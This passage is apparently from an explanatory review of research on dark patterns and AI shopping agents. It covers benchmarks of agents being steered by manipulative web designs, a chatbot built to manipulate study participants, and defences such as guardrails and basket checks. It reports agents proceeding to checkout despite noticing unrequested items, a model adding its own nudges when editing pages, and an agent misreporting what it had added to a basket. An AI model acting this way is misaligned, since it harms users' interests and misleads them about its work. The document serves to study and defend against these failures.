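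Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, avoid free rewriting for this reason. Their system, DPAgent, can only add a warning, highlight a link, block content, set cookie preferences or even out the appearance of competing options. It runs as a local proxy, a program between the browser and the internet that can read and alter the pages passing through it. When the computer is idle, DPAgent can repair frequently visited pages in advance and store the results. This saves time, but a stored shopping page may show an outdated price.

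In a test on 418 pages with 282 dark patterns that affect privacy, DPAgent found 243 of the patterns and repaired 218, or 77% of the total. In another test, on the home pages of 485 popular websites, it detected dark patterns on 167 pages. The researchers report that it failed to repair 47 pages, or 9.7% of the 485, but if only those 167 needed repair, the failure rate was 28%.

Some "repairs" leave the manipulation in place. For hidden information and forced actions, which made up almost 40% of the patterns in the test, DPAgent mainly adds a warning or highlights a link, so the user is protected only if the warning works.

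### Whether warnings protect people

Recognising a trick may not be enough to resist it. In a 2021 survey by Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, people who could identify manipulative designs still felt influenced by them. One participant, quoted in the paper's title, said, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it."

More recent experiments have measured what people do. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points. At one point, for example, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. After each attempt, the participant had to make a choice, and the researchers counted how often people chose what the chatbot had pushed.

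Without help, people did so 71.7% of the time. One group had an animated dog beside the chat that barked when a separate language model detected manipulation, and showed a short warning that users could dismiss. That lowered the rate to 53.7%. Another group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, which the researchers had expected to work best. Their rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no help or with dismissible warnings. Teaching people about the tricks beforehand had no significant effect, though with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small one.

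The successful warning did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups reported similar awareness afterwards. Flattery was especially effective. People flagged it only 4% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time. The warning seems to have helped by interrupting people just before a choice rather than by educating them.

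This experiment tested a chatbot, so a warning beside a pre-ticked box might work better or worse. But the shopping studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite also suggest that noticing manipulation is not enough to resist it. In one, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that an assistant was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. In another, many people who correctly identified the steering chose the promoted product anyway. In a security study, interfaces that briefly blocked a risky action worked better, making people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

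Lessons can still improve how people answer questions about manipulation. In *Mind the Dark* (2025), children who had a lesson on dark patterns were more certain how to respond to three scenarios from a mobile game. But a classroom exercise leaves out much of what makes these designs effective, such as the player's desire to get on with the game.

A general warning that "this page contains sneaking" is therefore unlikely to help the florist's customer much. A note beside the "Pay" button that reads "The shop added an $8 vase. Remove it?" is more likely to help, because the customer sees it when deciding whether to pay and can act on it.

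### How protection can backfire

People stop noticing warnings they see too often. Varying a warning's appearance slows this down, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, and people are less likely to disregard a warning that doesn't interrupt them in the middle of another task. Users would soon stop noticing warnings from an agent that warned about everything. When DPAgent explored 485 websites thoroughly, it reported at least one dark pattern on 98% of them. It makes more sense for an agent to save warnings for the checkout and quietly fix what it safely can.

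Hiding and rewriting can remove true information. GPT-4o usually deleted countdowns, low-stock messages and limited-time offers within two rounds. Schäfer and colleagues counted this as success because they had designed the messages to manipulate. On a real site, a florist may have only three bouquets left, and a customer who never sees the message may wait too long to order. The model also deleted earlier prices from several real sales pages, and occasionally removed the wrong price. A safer edit would keep the stock message but show it in plain type.

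An agent that changes a page can also add nudges of its own. In one of vom Bruch's tests, the original page had a fair, unticked box for subscribing to a newsletter. The model reworded it so that users seemed to have to tick the box to avoid subscribing. With the short instruction, GPT-4o often removed guilt-inducing wording but greyed out one of the buttons. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to make one button less prominent from designs in its training data.

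Even an agent that edits a page competently has to judge what counts as neutral. Two buttons of equal size still appear in some order, and an agent that highlights the cheapest bouquet is steering people as much as a florist who highlights the most expensive one. Users may not notice such steering, just as most SusBench participants did not notice that Guo and colleagues had altered the pages. The researchers made those changes with a browser extension, so a careless or dishonest provider of a protective extension could alter pages in the same way.

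Wrong warnings are a risk too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitors led people away from accurate content. This risk may make browser makers hesitate, and *Dark Patterns at Scale* suggested in 2019 that they might be wary of policing what websites display. At a minimum, an agent should mark what it has changed and keep the original page one click away. Schäfer and colleagues likewise recommend letting users switch the edits off.

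### Why apps are harder to alter

Everything described so far depends on the browser, but people do much of their shopping and scrolling in phone apps, where dark patterns are at least as common as on websites. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study of 240 Android apps that found dark patterns in 95% of them.

A native app is mostly compiled code and draws its own screens, so an extension usually has no page text to edit. The operating system also keeps apps separate, because a program that could rewrite the florist's app could also rewrite a banking app to show a false balance or a different payee.

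Android lets an agent make some changes to what other apps show. Its accessibility functions, which exist to help people with disabilities, let an authorised app read many of the elements on the screen and press buttons. Another permission lets an app draw on top of others. An agent could use these to untick the vase or cover the countdown, though the cover would have to move with the countdown as the user scrolls. It couldn't reword the florist's button or darken a pale link, except by covering it with an imitation. Apple doesn't give other companies' apps comparable access on the iPhone.

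A more drastic method is to modify the app before installing it. The altered copy no longer carries the developer's digital signature, so the app store can't update it in the usual way, and the user has to repeat the work after updates. The user also has to trust whoever made the changes with everything the app can do. For most people, it is more practical to open the florist's website in a browser, if the florist has one and offers the same prices there.

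## How often shopping agents are themselves tricked

An agent that handles the whole shopping task protects the user only if it is harder to fool than the user. There are good reasons to expect that it is. Software doesn't get tired or feel guilty about clicking a button labelled "No, let them wilt", and a button's brightness shouldn't matter to a program that can read every option.

Tests of agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 give this expectation little support. The figures for people given earlier came from two of these tests, DECEPTICON and SusBench. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six agents with 22 people on 16 purpose-built websites with one dark pattern each. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, but no people, on a purpose-built shop, news site, streaming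 service and health portal with 14 dark patterns that could be switched on and off.

| Study | Setting | Steering rate, agents | Steering rate, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 generated tasks | 60–79% | 31% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 100 archived real pages | 55–71% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | 313 tasks on 55 live sites | 32–38% | 33% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16 purpose-built sites | 0% for one agent, 38% for three others | 28% |
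| Ersoy and colleagues | Four purpose-built sites | 12–72% | Not tested |

Dark patterns steered people about 30% of the time in every test that included them. The rates for agents vary widely between tests, even when the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 was steered in 71% of attempts on DECEPTICON's generated tasks but only 32% in SusBench. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76% and 36%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the tests and from the software around the model.

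### Results by kind of dark pattern

Cuvin and colleagues gave each of six agents ten attempts at every task. Without dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks themselves were easy. The table shows the results on the generated tasks with dark patterns.

| Kind | People steered | Agents steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | 54.5% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 86–100% |
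| Forced action | 33.8% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 60–94% |

Social proof had the least effect on people, but it steered five of the six agents in about nine attempts out of ten. Sneaking was the only kind of dark pattern that an agent resisted better than people did, and the difference was slight. That agent ran on OpenAI's o3 and had the lowest overall steering rate, at 60%.

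Agents performed much more like people in SusBench, where Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the 29 participants and the five agents, either overall or for any single kind of dark pattern. Both groups did badly on designs that are easy to overlook. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time, and agents 13% to 37%. For trick wording, the avoidance rates were 47% for people and 34% to 52% for agents. Both groups did well on designs that apply open pressure, such as fake social proof, which people avoided 91% of the time and agents at least 92%.

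All six agents that Tang and colleagues tested also resisted open pressure from social proof, urgency, scarcity claims and shaming. They mostly failed on pre-ticked boxes, confusing questions and terms that they had to open and read, which people struggled with too. The studies' results therefore differ most on social proof, which almost always worked on agents in one test and almost never in the other two.

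### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the tasks required the agent to handle the claim differently. In Guo and colleagues' example, a made-up claim about other customers appears beside a free-trial button. The user never asked for a trial, so the agent can click "No, thanks" and carry on. In DECEPTICON, the agent often has to choose between products, and choosing the one with the claim counts as being steered. An agent told to buy "the best" air fryer has some reason to consider popularity, but it can't tell from the page whether the popularity is real.

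Whether an agent counts as tricked also depends on how researchers interpret what the user wanted. A vase in an order for flowers is a clear mistake, but other cases are less clear. When an agent shopping for a water bottle clicked "Accept All Cookies", Ersoy and colleagues counted it as steered, although the user had said nothing about cookies. In SusBench, an agent failed the hidden-information tasks if it never opened the line that concealed the details, such as "See extra fee of the product". People opened such lines only 18% of the time and agents 8% to 15%. Failing to open them is a weakness, but a less serious one than buying something unwanted.

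Artificial websites can't fully explain why the agents did so badly, because the agents in DECEPTICON did almost as badly on archived real pages. The selection of tasks may have played a part. Cuvin and colleagues started with 1,990 generated candidates and kept 600. Their method allows a language model to make a design more effective after seeing an agent attempt the task, but they ran only one round to avoid tailoring the designs to that agent. Human reviewers then removed candidates that were faulty, redundant or unsolvable. Checking that each dark pattern worked may have favoured the stronger designs, although agent failure was not a criterion for keeping a task. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, used one website per pattern, so a single weak design could make a whole category look harmless.

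The software around the model matters at least as much as the model itself. It determines what the model sees, how its instructions are worded and which actions it can take. Ersoy and colleagues ran six agents on the same model, GPT-4o, and the steering rate ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

Part of this comes from how the agent perceives the page. The two agents in SusBench that saw only screenshots avoided pop-up advertisements 66% of the time, because they often missed a faint close button. Agents using the open-source program Browser Use also received a list of the page's elements, which included that button, and avoided the pop-ups in at least 93% of cases. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% of them, while Browser Use with Gemini or Claude avoided fewer than half. Browser Use had drawn a box around the button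 that left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. An agent given both code and image can therefore still miss a clue that is visible in one of them.

Giving agents images can make them easier to steer. In a side test by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns steered the model GLM-4.5V 65% of the time when it worked from labelled screenshots and 45% when it worked from page code alone, though it completed a similar share of tasks either way (47% and 42%). Ersoy and colleagues tested three agents with and without images, and dark patterns steered two of them more often with images.

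Finally, the studies handled requests for confirmation differently. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, didn't fall for any of the 16 designs that Tang and colleagues tested, but in five cases it avoided the trap by stopping to ask the user. In SusBench, an automatic reply answered "yes" whenever an OpenAI agent asked for permission, which made the test practical to run but removed the protection a careful user would provide.

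### How agents go wrong

Cuvin and colleagues read the reasoning that agents wrote before each action and found three common mistakes. In the first, the agent ignores the manipulation. For example, a shop adds a donation to the basket, and the agent goes to the checkout without mentioning it.

In the second, the agent trusts what the page claims. One shop sold Air Fryer A for $882.90 and Air Fryer B for the same price, supposedly reduced from $1,669.99. The agent bought B because it concluded, with only the crossed-out price as evidence, that B was better value or had originally been of higher quality.

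In the third kind of mistake, the agent recognises the trick but reasons incorrectly about how to respond. A form asked whether the user would "oppose not allowing us to share your personal information" with other companies. The agent identified the deceptive double negative and worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow". It then chose "yes" to refuse, which gave the company permission. Cuvin and colleagues expect the first two mistakes to be easier to fix because they come from a lack of awareness or scepticism, while the third requires better reasoning.

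In a related example, an agent reasoned its way out of a correct decision. A pop-up urged customers to buy Air Fryer B before it was "Soon Gone Forever!", above a button marked "SECURE IT NOW!". When limited to brief reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and later bought another fryer. When allowed to reason for much longer, it also closed the pop-up, but then recalled the message, took it as a possible sign of a worthwhile product, and bought B.

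Tang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes fell for dark patterns they had recognised and avoided others they had not. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns, yet most avoided more than six, often by luck. GPT-4o, for example, avoided the manipulation on an emotionally worded product page because it picked the first reasonably priced item, and it never mentioned the wording. The same habit might have failed on a site that listed the cheapest item last.

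Two agents, running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, saw a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and left it ticked. One of them reasoned that because the box was already ticked, there was nothing to do. The Claude agent also noticed an extra item in the basket but still went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents putting finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. The examples fit that explanation, but an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its action, and Operator gave its reasons only after acting.

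An obviously suspicious web address made almost no difference in one test. When Cuvin and colleagues told GLM-4.5V that the shop's address was evilwebsitetryingtotrickyou.com, the steering rate was 65%, compared with 67% for shoppingwebsite.com.

An agent that resists each dark pattern alone can still fail when a site combines several. On the news site built by Ersoy and colleagues, an agent had to copy the first sentence of an article. It ignored a political advertisement asking for donations when the site had no other dark patterns. When the researchers added three obstructive pop-up windows, the agent began clicking on elements behind them, apparently without a plan, and one click landed on "donate now". Real sites often combine dark patterns, so tests with only one per page may understate the risk.

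### Whether a watching person helps

Some commercial agents let the user watch them work and step in. To test this kind of supervision, Tang and colleagues had each of their 22 participants do eight tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight. When supervising, participants watched recordings, which they could let run to show approval or skip to show disagreement. Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided 72% of the dark patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising.

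| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing question | 46% | 82% |
| Unrequested item in the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Information hidden in the terms | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about ten to twelve people did each task in each condition, so the small differences are weak evidence. The improvements on default settings and confusing questions are large enough to take more seriously.

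Supervisors often avoided dark patterns by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protects the user but leaves the task unfinished. Supervisors also became slightly less likely to report noticing anything manipulative, because they followed the agent's choices and paid less attention to the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent acted as it did.

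The registration task shows that asking for confirmation may achieve little. When Operator worked alone, it paused to ask the user, which counted as safe. But when people supervised it, three quarters of them let the unnecessary registration go ahead. Some participants regarded registering as normal, so they had no reason to object. Supervision would probably work less well at home than in the study, where researchers paid people to watch and most tasks were short. A user who has to watch every step of a flower order gains little by delegating it.

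### Whether more capable agents are safer

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that greater capability makes agents easier to manipulate. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. From the smallest to the largest, task completion rose from 12% to 39%, but the steering rate also rose, from roughly 40% to 74%. When they raised the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning from 256 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), its steering rate rose from 39% to 71%. More reasoning made little difference for o3, whose rate stayed between 67% and 70%.

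The increase may have come mainly from extra reasoning helping the agent get far enough to be tricked, rather than making it more gullible. With 256 tokens, Gemini completed the task in 16% of attempts and dark patterns steered it in 39%. At least 45% of attempts ended in neither result, presumably because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. If no attempt counted as both completed and steered, dark patterns steered Gemini in 70% of the attempts that reached either result, compared with 60% with 2,048 tokens and 73% with 16,384. The smallest Qwen model also reached neither result in more than 40% of attempts.

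Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents for operating computers gave similarly ambiguous results. On 60 of the tasks, dark patterns steered Anthropic's agent in 47% of attempts and OpenAI's in 42%, compared with 60% to 79% in the main test. These lower rates may not reflect better resistance, because the agents completed only 35% and 23% of the tasks, respectively, and many of the remaining attempts failed.

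Ersoy and colleagues recorded both whether the agent completed its task and whether the dark pattern steered it, so their results distinguish an agent that resists the pattern from one that fails the task. The table gives the share of attempts with each result.

| Agent | Completed, not steered | Completed, steered | Failed, not steered | Failed, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserUse | 14% | 46% | 17% | 23% |
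| Skyvern | 16% | 41% | 12% | 32% |
| DoBrowser | 16% | 30% | 38% | 17% |
| VisualWebArena | 13% | 6% | 56% | 26% |
| WebArena | 18% | 5% | 67% | 10% |
| Agent-E | 22% | 8% | 66% | 4% |

The first column shows the outcome the user wants, which no agent achieved in more than 22% of attempts. Agent-E has the lowest steering rate, slightly below WebArena's, but two thirds of Agent-E's attempts ended in harmless failure. The researchers watched 50 recordings of such failures by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before the dark pattern could take effect.

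Task failure doesn't fully explain the difference between agents. Among completed tasks, dark patterns steered Agent-E in about 28% of cases and BrowserUse in about 77%. Perhaps the weaker agents mainly completed tasks where the dark pattern was easy to bypass, or perhaps their design made them more resistant.

Another experiment supports the idea that a dark pattern only works on an agent that understands it. Ersoy and colleagues changed a pop-up for a premium subscription in several ways, for example by replacing the text on its buttons with images of that text. The more capable agents then completed fewer tasks, and in several cases they also fell for the pop-up less often. This kind of resistance doesn't help users, because an agent that can't read the buttons can't do the shopping either.

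### Results for newer models

Agents have improved quickly, and two studies from 2026 tested later models. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested five models on 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of manipulation. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. In the simpler version of the test, the agents' instructions warned them in only one sentence that websites might not be trustworthy.

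GPT-5.1 never clicked on ordinary pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on them in 62% of attempts, and in every attempt when another language model had tailored the message to the user's task. But when the shop altered the order itself, all five models went ahead every time they reached the checkout, with an unrequested donation in the basket and with a total 20% higher than the prices on the page implied. An inflated total is closer to fraud than to an ordinary dark pattern. An agent could catch it by adding up the prices, which suggests that the models were able to check the order but didn't.

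In the most recent study, *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon built nine imitation marketplaces and gave agents shopping requests with exactly one best answer, such as the only laptop that met every requirement and came first on every stated preference. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version that used eight steering methods at once, including sponsored placement, fees that appear late, preselected extras and scarcity messages. The marketplaces contained no false information about products, and the agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

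Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 79% of the time in neutral marketplaces and 17% of the time in marketplaces that steered them. The strongest agent in this comparison, which used the GPT-5.6 Sol model with little reasoning, fell from 91% to 54%. Agents that missed the best product didn't necessarily buy the one they were steered toward, so these figures don't measure how often steering succeeded. The study has no results for people, who might well have missed many of the best products too.

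In CAVEAT, unlike in DECEPTICON, more capable models did better. When the general shopping site tried to steer agents, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it in 12% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 52%, all with little reasoning. With much more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. The two studies partly disagree because they treat failure differently. An agent that gets stuck has a low steering rate, which counts as a good result in DECEPTICON, but it also buys nothing, which counts as a bad one in CAVEAT. However, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time when the site was neutral, even with little reasoning. Its improvement from 52% to 90% is therefore a gain in resistance to steering, and good evidence against a general rule that more reasoning makes agents easier to trick.

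Li and colleagues also switched on one method at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning. Sponsored placement lowered its success from 100% to 63%, favourable ranking to 75% and late fees to 83%. Each of the other five methods, which included scarcity and popularity messages, preselected extras and obstruction, lowered it by at most ten percentage points. For this model, the order in which the shop showed products was a bigger problem than the pressure tactics that had worked on earlier agents. These pressure tactics were also milder than DECEPTICON's, since none involved a false claim.

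Prominence made the agent more likely to buy a product, not just to notice it. In another test, the agent looked at an inferior product in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. When the product was moved into a sponsored position near the top of the results, the agent looked at it in all 60 attempts and bought it in 48.

Searching a large shop remained a serious weakness. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol with a lot of reasoning found the best one in 90% of attempts when the marketplace was neutral. With the steering on, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best available. Few shoppers would read 88 pages either, and many would be happy with what the agent bought. The user ends up with a somewhat worse or more expensive product, which is less harmful than an unwanted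 subscription but much harder to notice.

It is unclear whether anyone has run comparable tests on the models released since GPT-5.6. The 60% to 79% rate in DECEPTICON is for agents from 2025, and later results suggest it is too high for a strong current model facing countdowns and popularity claims. We don't yet know whether such a model does better than a person, because neither of the 2026 tests of newer models included people or took place on live websites.

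## Making a shopping agent harder to steer

A builder can add several defences around the same model. The least demanding is a better description of what the user wants. The others need more computation, more of the user's attention or extra training.

### Writing a precise mandate

An instruction like "Some nice flowers for about $30" lets the florist's website fill in the details. A useful mandate names the product and quantity, sets a price cap and defines what the cap covers, rules out extras, and gives the agent a rule for choosing between products that qualify. An example is "One bouquet, at most $30 including delivery and tax, nothing else, the cheapest with at least four stars."

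Users easily forget to tell an agent how to choose between products. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol shopping requests with two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop. In 45 of 50 attempts, the agent bought the product that best met the first preference among those it had inspected. When the researchers swapped the order, 41 of 50 purchases followed the new first preference. If the order of preferences can set an agent's priorities, a shop's "Bestseller" badge may do so too.

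The mandate should also stay fixed while the agent shops. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) presents a defence called Veer, which uses the original request to work out what the user has authorised. Information on a page can help Veer identify which bouquet the user meant, but can't add permissions.

A clear spending limit doesn't help if the agent never compares it with the price. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) includes a record of an agent that had to find a shirt for less than $50. With no dark pattern involved, the agent opened a page showing a price of $55, chose a colour and size, and clicked "Buy Now".

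Sometimes a shop doesn't publish enough information for an agent to compare the full cost with the user's budget. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort that listed a nightly rate including a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether a stay fitted the budget. In the paper's automated assessment of 330 online merchants, the full cost was clear from the published information at only 18. The number is low partly because the software couldn't read some pages, and a shopper may still see the total at the checkout. But a mandate should specify what the agent does when it can't establish the total, and stopping is the safe default.

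### Instructions and guardrail models

The next step is to tell the agent about dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples to the instructions of four agents and told them not to be influenced. In a separate test, they gave the agents warnings like those a guardrail model would produce. The table shows the steering rates on DECEPTICON's 600 generated tasks.

| Model | No defence | Instructions | Guardrail warnings |
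| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 62.7% | 46.1% |

The average reductions the paper reports, 12% for instructions and 28.6% for guardrail warnings, are percentage points, as the last row confirms. Instructions prevented about 16% of the manipulations that succeeded without a defence, and guardrail warnings prevented about 38%. Average task success rose from 23.4% without a defence to 42.6% with instructions and 58.3% with guardrail warnings. Even the best-defended agent was steered more often than the study's human participants, who were steered 31% of the time.

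The guardrail figures are a best case. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers assumed a perfect detector and always gave the agent the warning for the right kind of dark pattern. They tested real detectors separately:

| Detector | Correct at least once in the task | Correct at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% |
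| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% |

We estimate that GPT-5 with its own detector would be steered in roughly 49% of tasks (0.69 × 39.4% + 0.31 × 70.8%). This assumes that the warning helps as much as it did in the test when the detector finds the pattern, which happens in 69% of tasks, and doesn't help otherwise. At that rate, roughly half of the guardrail's advantage over plain instructions disappears. The real rate could be higher, because some detections would come after the agent had already clicked.

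The wording of the warnings also makes the results look better than they are. For urgency and social proof, where the agent improved most, the warnings told it to pick any other item that the pattern didn't affect. This works well in a test where the promoted product is always the wrong one. On a real site, the cheapest suitable bouquet might carry the message "14 people are viewing this", and the agent would pay more for another one.

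Agents improved much less on misdirection, and did worse on it with guardrail warnings than with general instructions. Misleading text is hard to tell apart from the site's ordinary content, and an agent can know that a question is a trick without knowing which answer protects the user. The warning was only an instruction to avoid being misled and focus on the task. Obstruction also remained hard to counter, because an agent that recognises a deliberately difficult process still has to find its way through several steps, and the warning didn't explain how.

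Some agents recognised a problem and went ahead anyway. One agent given the extra instructions noticed that express shipping was already selected, called it "a bit pricey" and continued looking for the checkout button. Another, given guardrail warnings, identified a "HOT DEAL!" pop-up for a vinyl cutter as a pressure tactic, then decided that the deal could save money and added the cutter to the basket.

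Yang and colleagues retested both defences with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On the websites built by Ersoy and colleagues, with one dark pattern at a time, instructions lowered the steering rate from 29.5% to 17.0%, while a guardrail model lowered it only to 27.3%. On the shopping tasks of Shi, Fang and Chen, the guardrail lowered the rate from 37.5% to 12.4%, while instructions lowered it only to 26.7%. Neither defence is reliably better, so a builder has to test both with the particular agent.

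A guardrail may work better if it is not given the page's design. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to grant only the permissions a task needed, such as access to one photo instead of the whole library. When the interface preselected and highlighted an overly broad permission, three agents completed 98% to 100% of the tasks but chose the right permission in only 12% to 40%.

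The researchers' defence has the agent copy the options into a text list. A second model receives the user's request, the list and the agent's choice, but no screenshot. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and the second model makes the final decision. This raised correct choices to between 96% and 100% without reducing task completion. For one of the agents, Qwen2.5-VL, an instruction to grant the minimum had alone raised correct choices from 26% to 68%.

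Hiding the screenshot removes the influence of colour and size, but presumably not of confusing wording, since the second model reads the same words. It also helps only a little with obstruction. When the site added two confirmation dialogs, Qwen2.5-VL completed the task with the right permission in 50% of attempts, down from 82% on a neutral page. Adding the second model raised this only to 60%.

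### Checking the basket before paying

A basket check compares the order with the mandate just before payment, without judging whether the design is manipulative. Suppose the user asked for flowers under $30, including delivery, and the florist's basket contains three lines:

| Line | Price | Comparison with the mandate | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | $28 | Requested, and under the cap | Keeps them |
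| Vase | $12 | Not requested | Removes it |
| Premium shipping | $15 | Delivery is necessary, but this upgrade is not | Selects the cheapest delivery |

The order starts at $55. If standard delivery is free, the corrected total is $28 and the agent can pay. If it costs $5, the total is $33, so the agent has to find a bouquet under $25 or ask the user to raise the cap.

Checking only the total would have stopped this order without identifying the problem. It would also have let through a vase cheap enough to fit under the spending cap, which the line-by-line comparison catches. The check should look for extras as well as missing items. In one conversation in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the basket held everything the customer wanted, but those items made up only 34% of its contents. In another, the agent told the customer it had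 added a cap and a hat before it had, so the check has to use the shop's record of the basket rather than the agent's account.

A builder can put these rules in the agent's instructions, but ordinary program code is better for the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues ran shopping tests that included unrequested donations and inflated totals. Telling agents to verify the items and the sum before checkout cut the share that proceeded with an unrequested item from 100% to between 11% and 27%, depending on the model. But when the total was inflated by 20%, between 75% and 100% still proceeded. GPT-5.1 missed this error every time, though it did better when the total was 50% or 100% too high.

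A program that adds up the lines can't make this mistake if it reads them correctly. If the basket contains only $28 flowers and the total is $33.60, the program finds $5.60 that no line accounts for. A language model is useful for deciding whether "Seasonal mix, medium" counts as flowers, after which the code can handle quantities, sums and limits. The same check should cover recurring charges, newsletter boxes and data-sharing settings, which may not appear as basket lines.

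The agent also has to repair the order, because stopping protects the user but doesn't get them the flowers. With the extra instructions, GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of the tasks with unrequested items, down from 53%. Veer tries to correct the problem. Before each action, it predicts the consequences and compares them with what the user authorised. If checkout would also buy a vase, it plans clicks to remove the vase but keep the flowers, carries them out one at a time and checks each result before the agent continues shopping.

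On the single-pattern websites, Veer lowered the rate of steering from 29.5% to 4.5% and raised the share of tasks completed without manipulation from 60.2% to 85.2%. When Yang and colleagues made it block actions instead of repairing the page, the share completed without manipulation was 50.0%. When several dark patterns appeared together, the full version was still steered in 14.7% of attempts. Veer relies on language models for its predictions and plans, so it can misread a page in ways that fixed code can't.

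### The wrong product at an allowed price

A basket with one $28 bouquet and free delivery passes every check, even if an equally good bouquet costs $20 on the next page. The florist may have used a sponsored position or a large discount label to steer the agent to the more expensive one. The basket check misses this because it doesn't compare the agent's choice with the alternatives it overlooked.

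Li and colleagues tested a defence meant to protect the agent's choice of product. Before browsing, the agent turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and stated priorities. Before buying, it can call a verification tool that prompts it to show, with evidence from the shop, that it has searched enough, and to check whether a missing or conflicting fact could change the decision. The researchers also gave agents the same advice as ordinary instructions, to find out whether the tools added anything. The table shows how often agents bought the best product in marketplaces that steered them.

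| Test | No defence | Advice only | List and verification tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General shop, GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In the large shop, the fixed list alone achieved 6.7% and the verification tool alone 66.7%. A precise mandate is evidently not enough if the agent stops at the first page of results. These figures come from only 15 attempts per defence, but the difference between advice and the tool is too big to dismiss.

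The agent took 2.6 times as long with the full defence as it did unprotected. The advice made it take 2.2 times as long but helped much less, so extra time alone doesn't explain the full defence's improvement. The longer search is probably worthwhile for a laptop or a holiday rental, but a user buying a $28 bouquet may not care about missing a slightly better one.

### When to ask the user

Confirmation can catch mistakes that the other defences miss, but it uses up the attention that delegation is supposed to save. A rough rule is to ask when

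*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the purchase is wrong, *d* the chance that the user would notice when asked, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the interruption. Suppose answering takes 20 seconds and the user values their time at $18 an hour, so *c* is $0.10. With *d* at 80%, even a 1% chance of accidentally starting an $86 subscription justifies a question, since the expected saving is $0.69. A 20% chance of wrongly paying for $0.50 gift wrap doesn't, since the expected saving is only $0.08. The agent should leave the gift wrap out and mention it afterwards.

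The value of *d* is often much lower than 80%. In Tang and colleagues' study, for example, most supervisors let an unnecessary registration go ahead. Frequent questions probably lower it further, just as people pay less attention to warnings they see often. An agent that asks about everything may therefore offer less protection than one that asks rarely.

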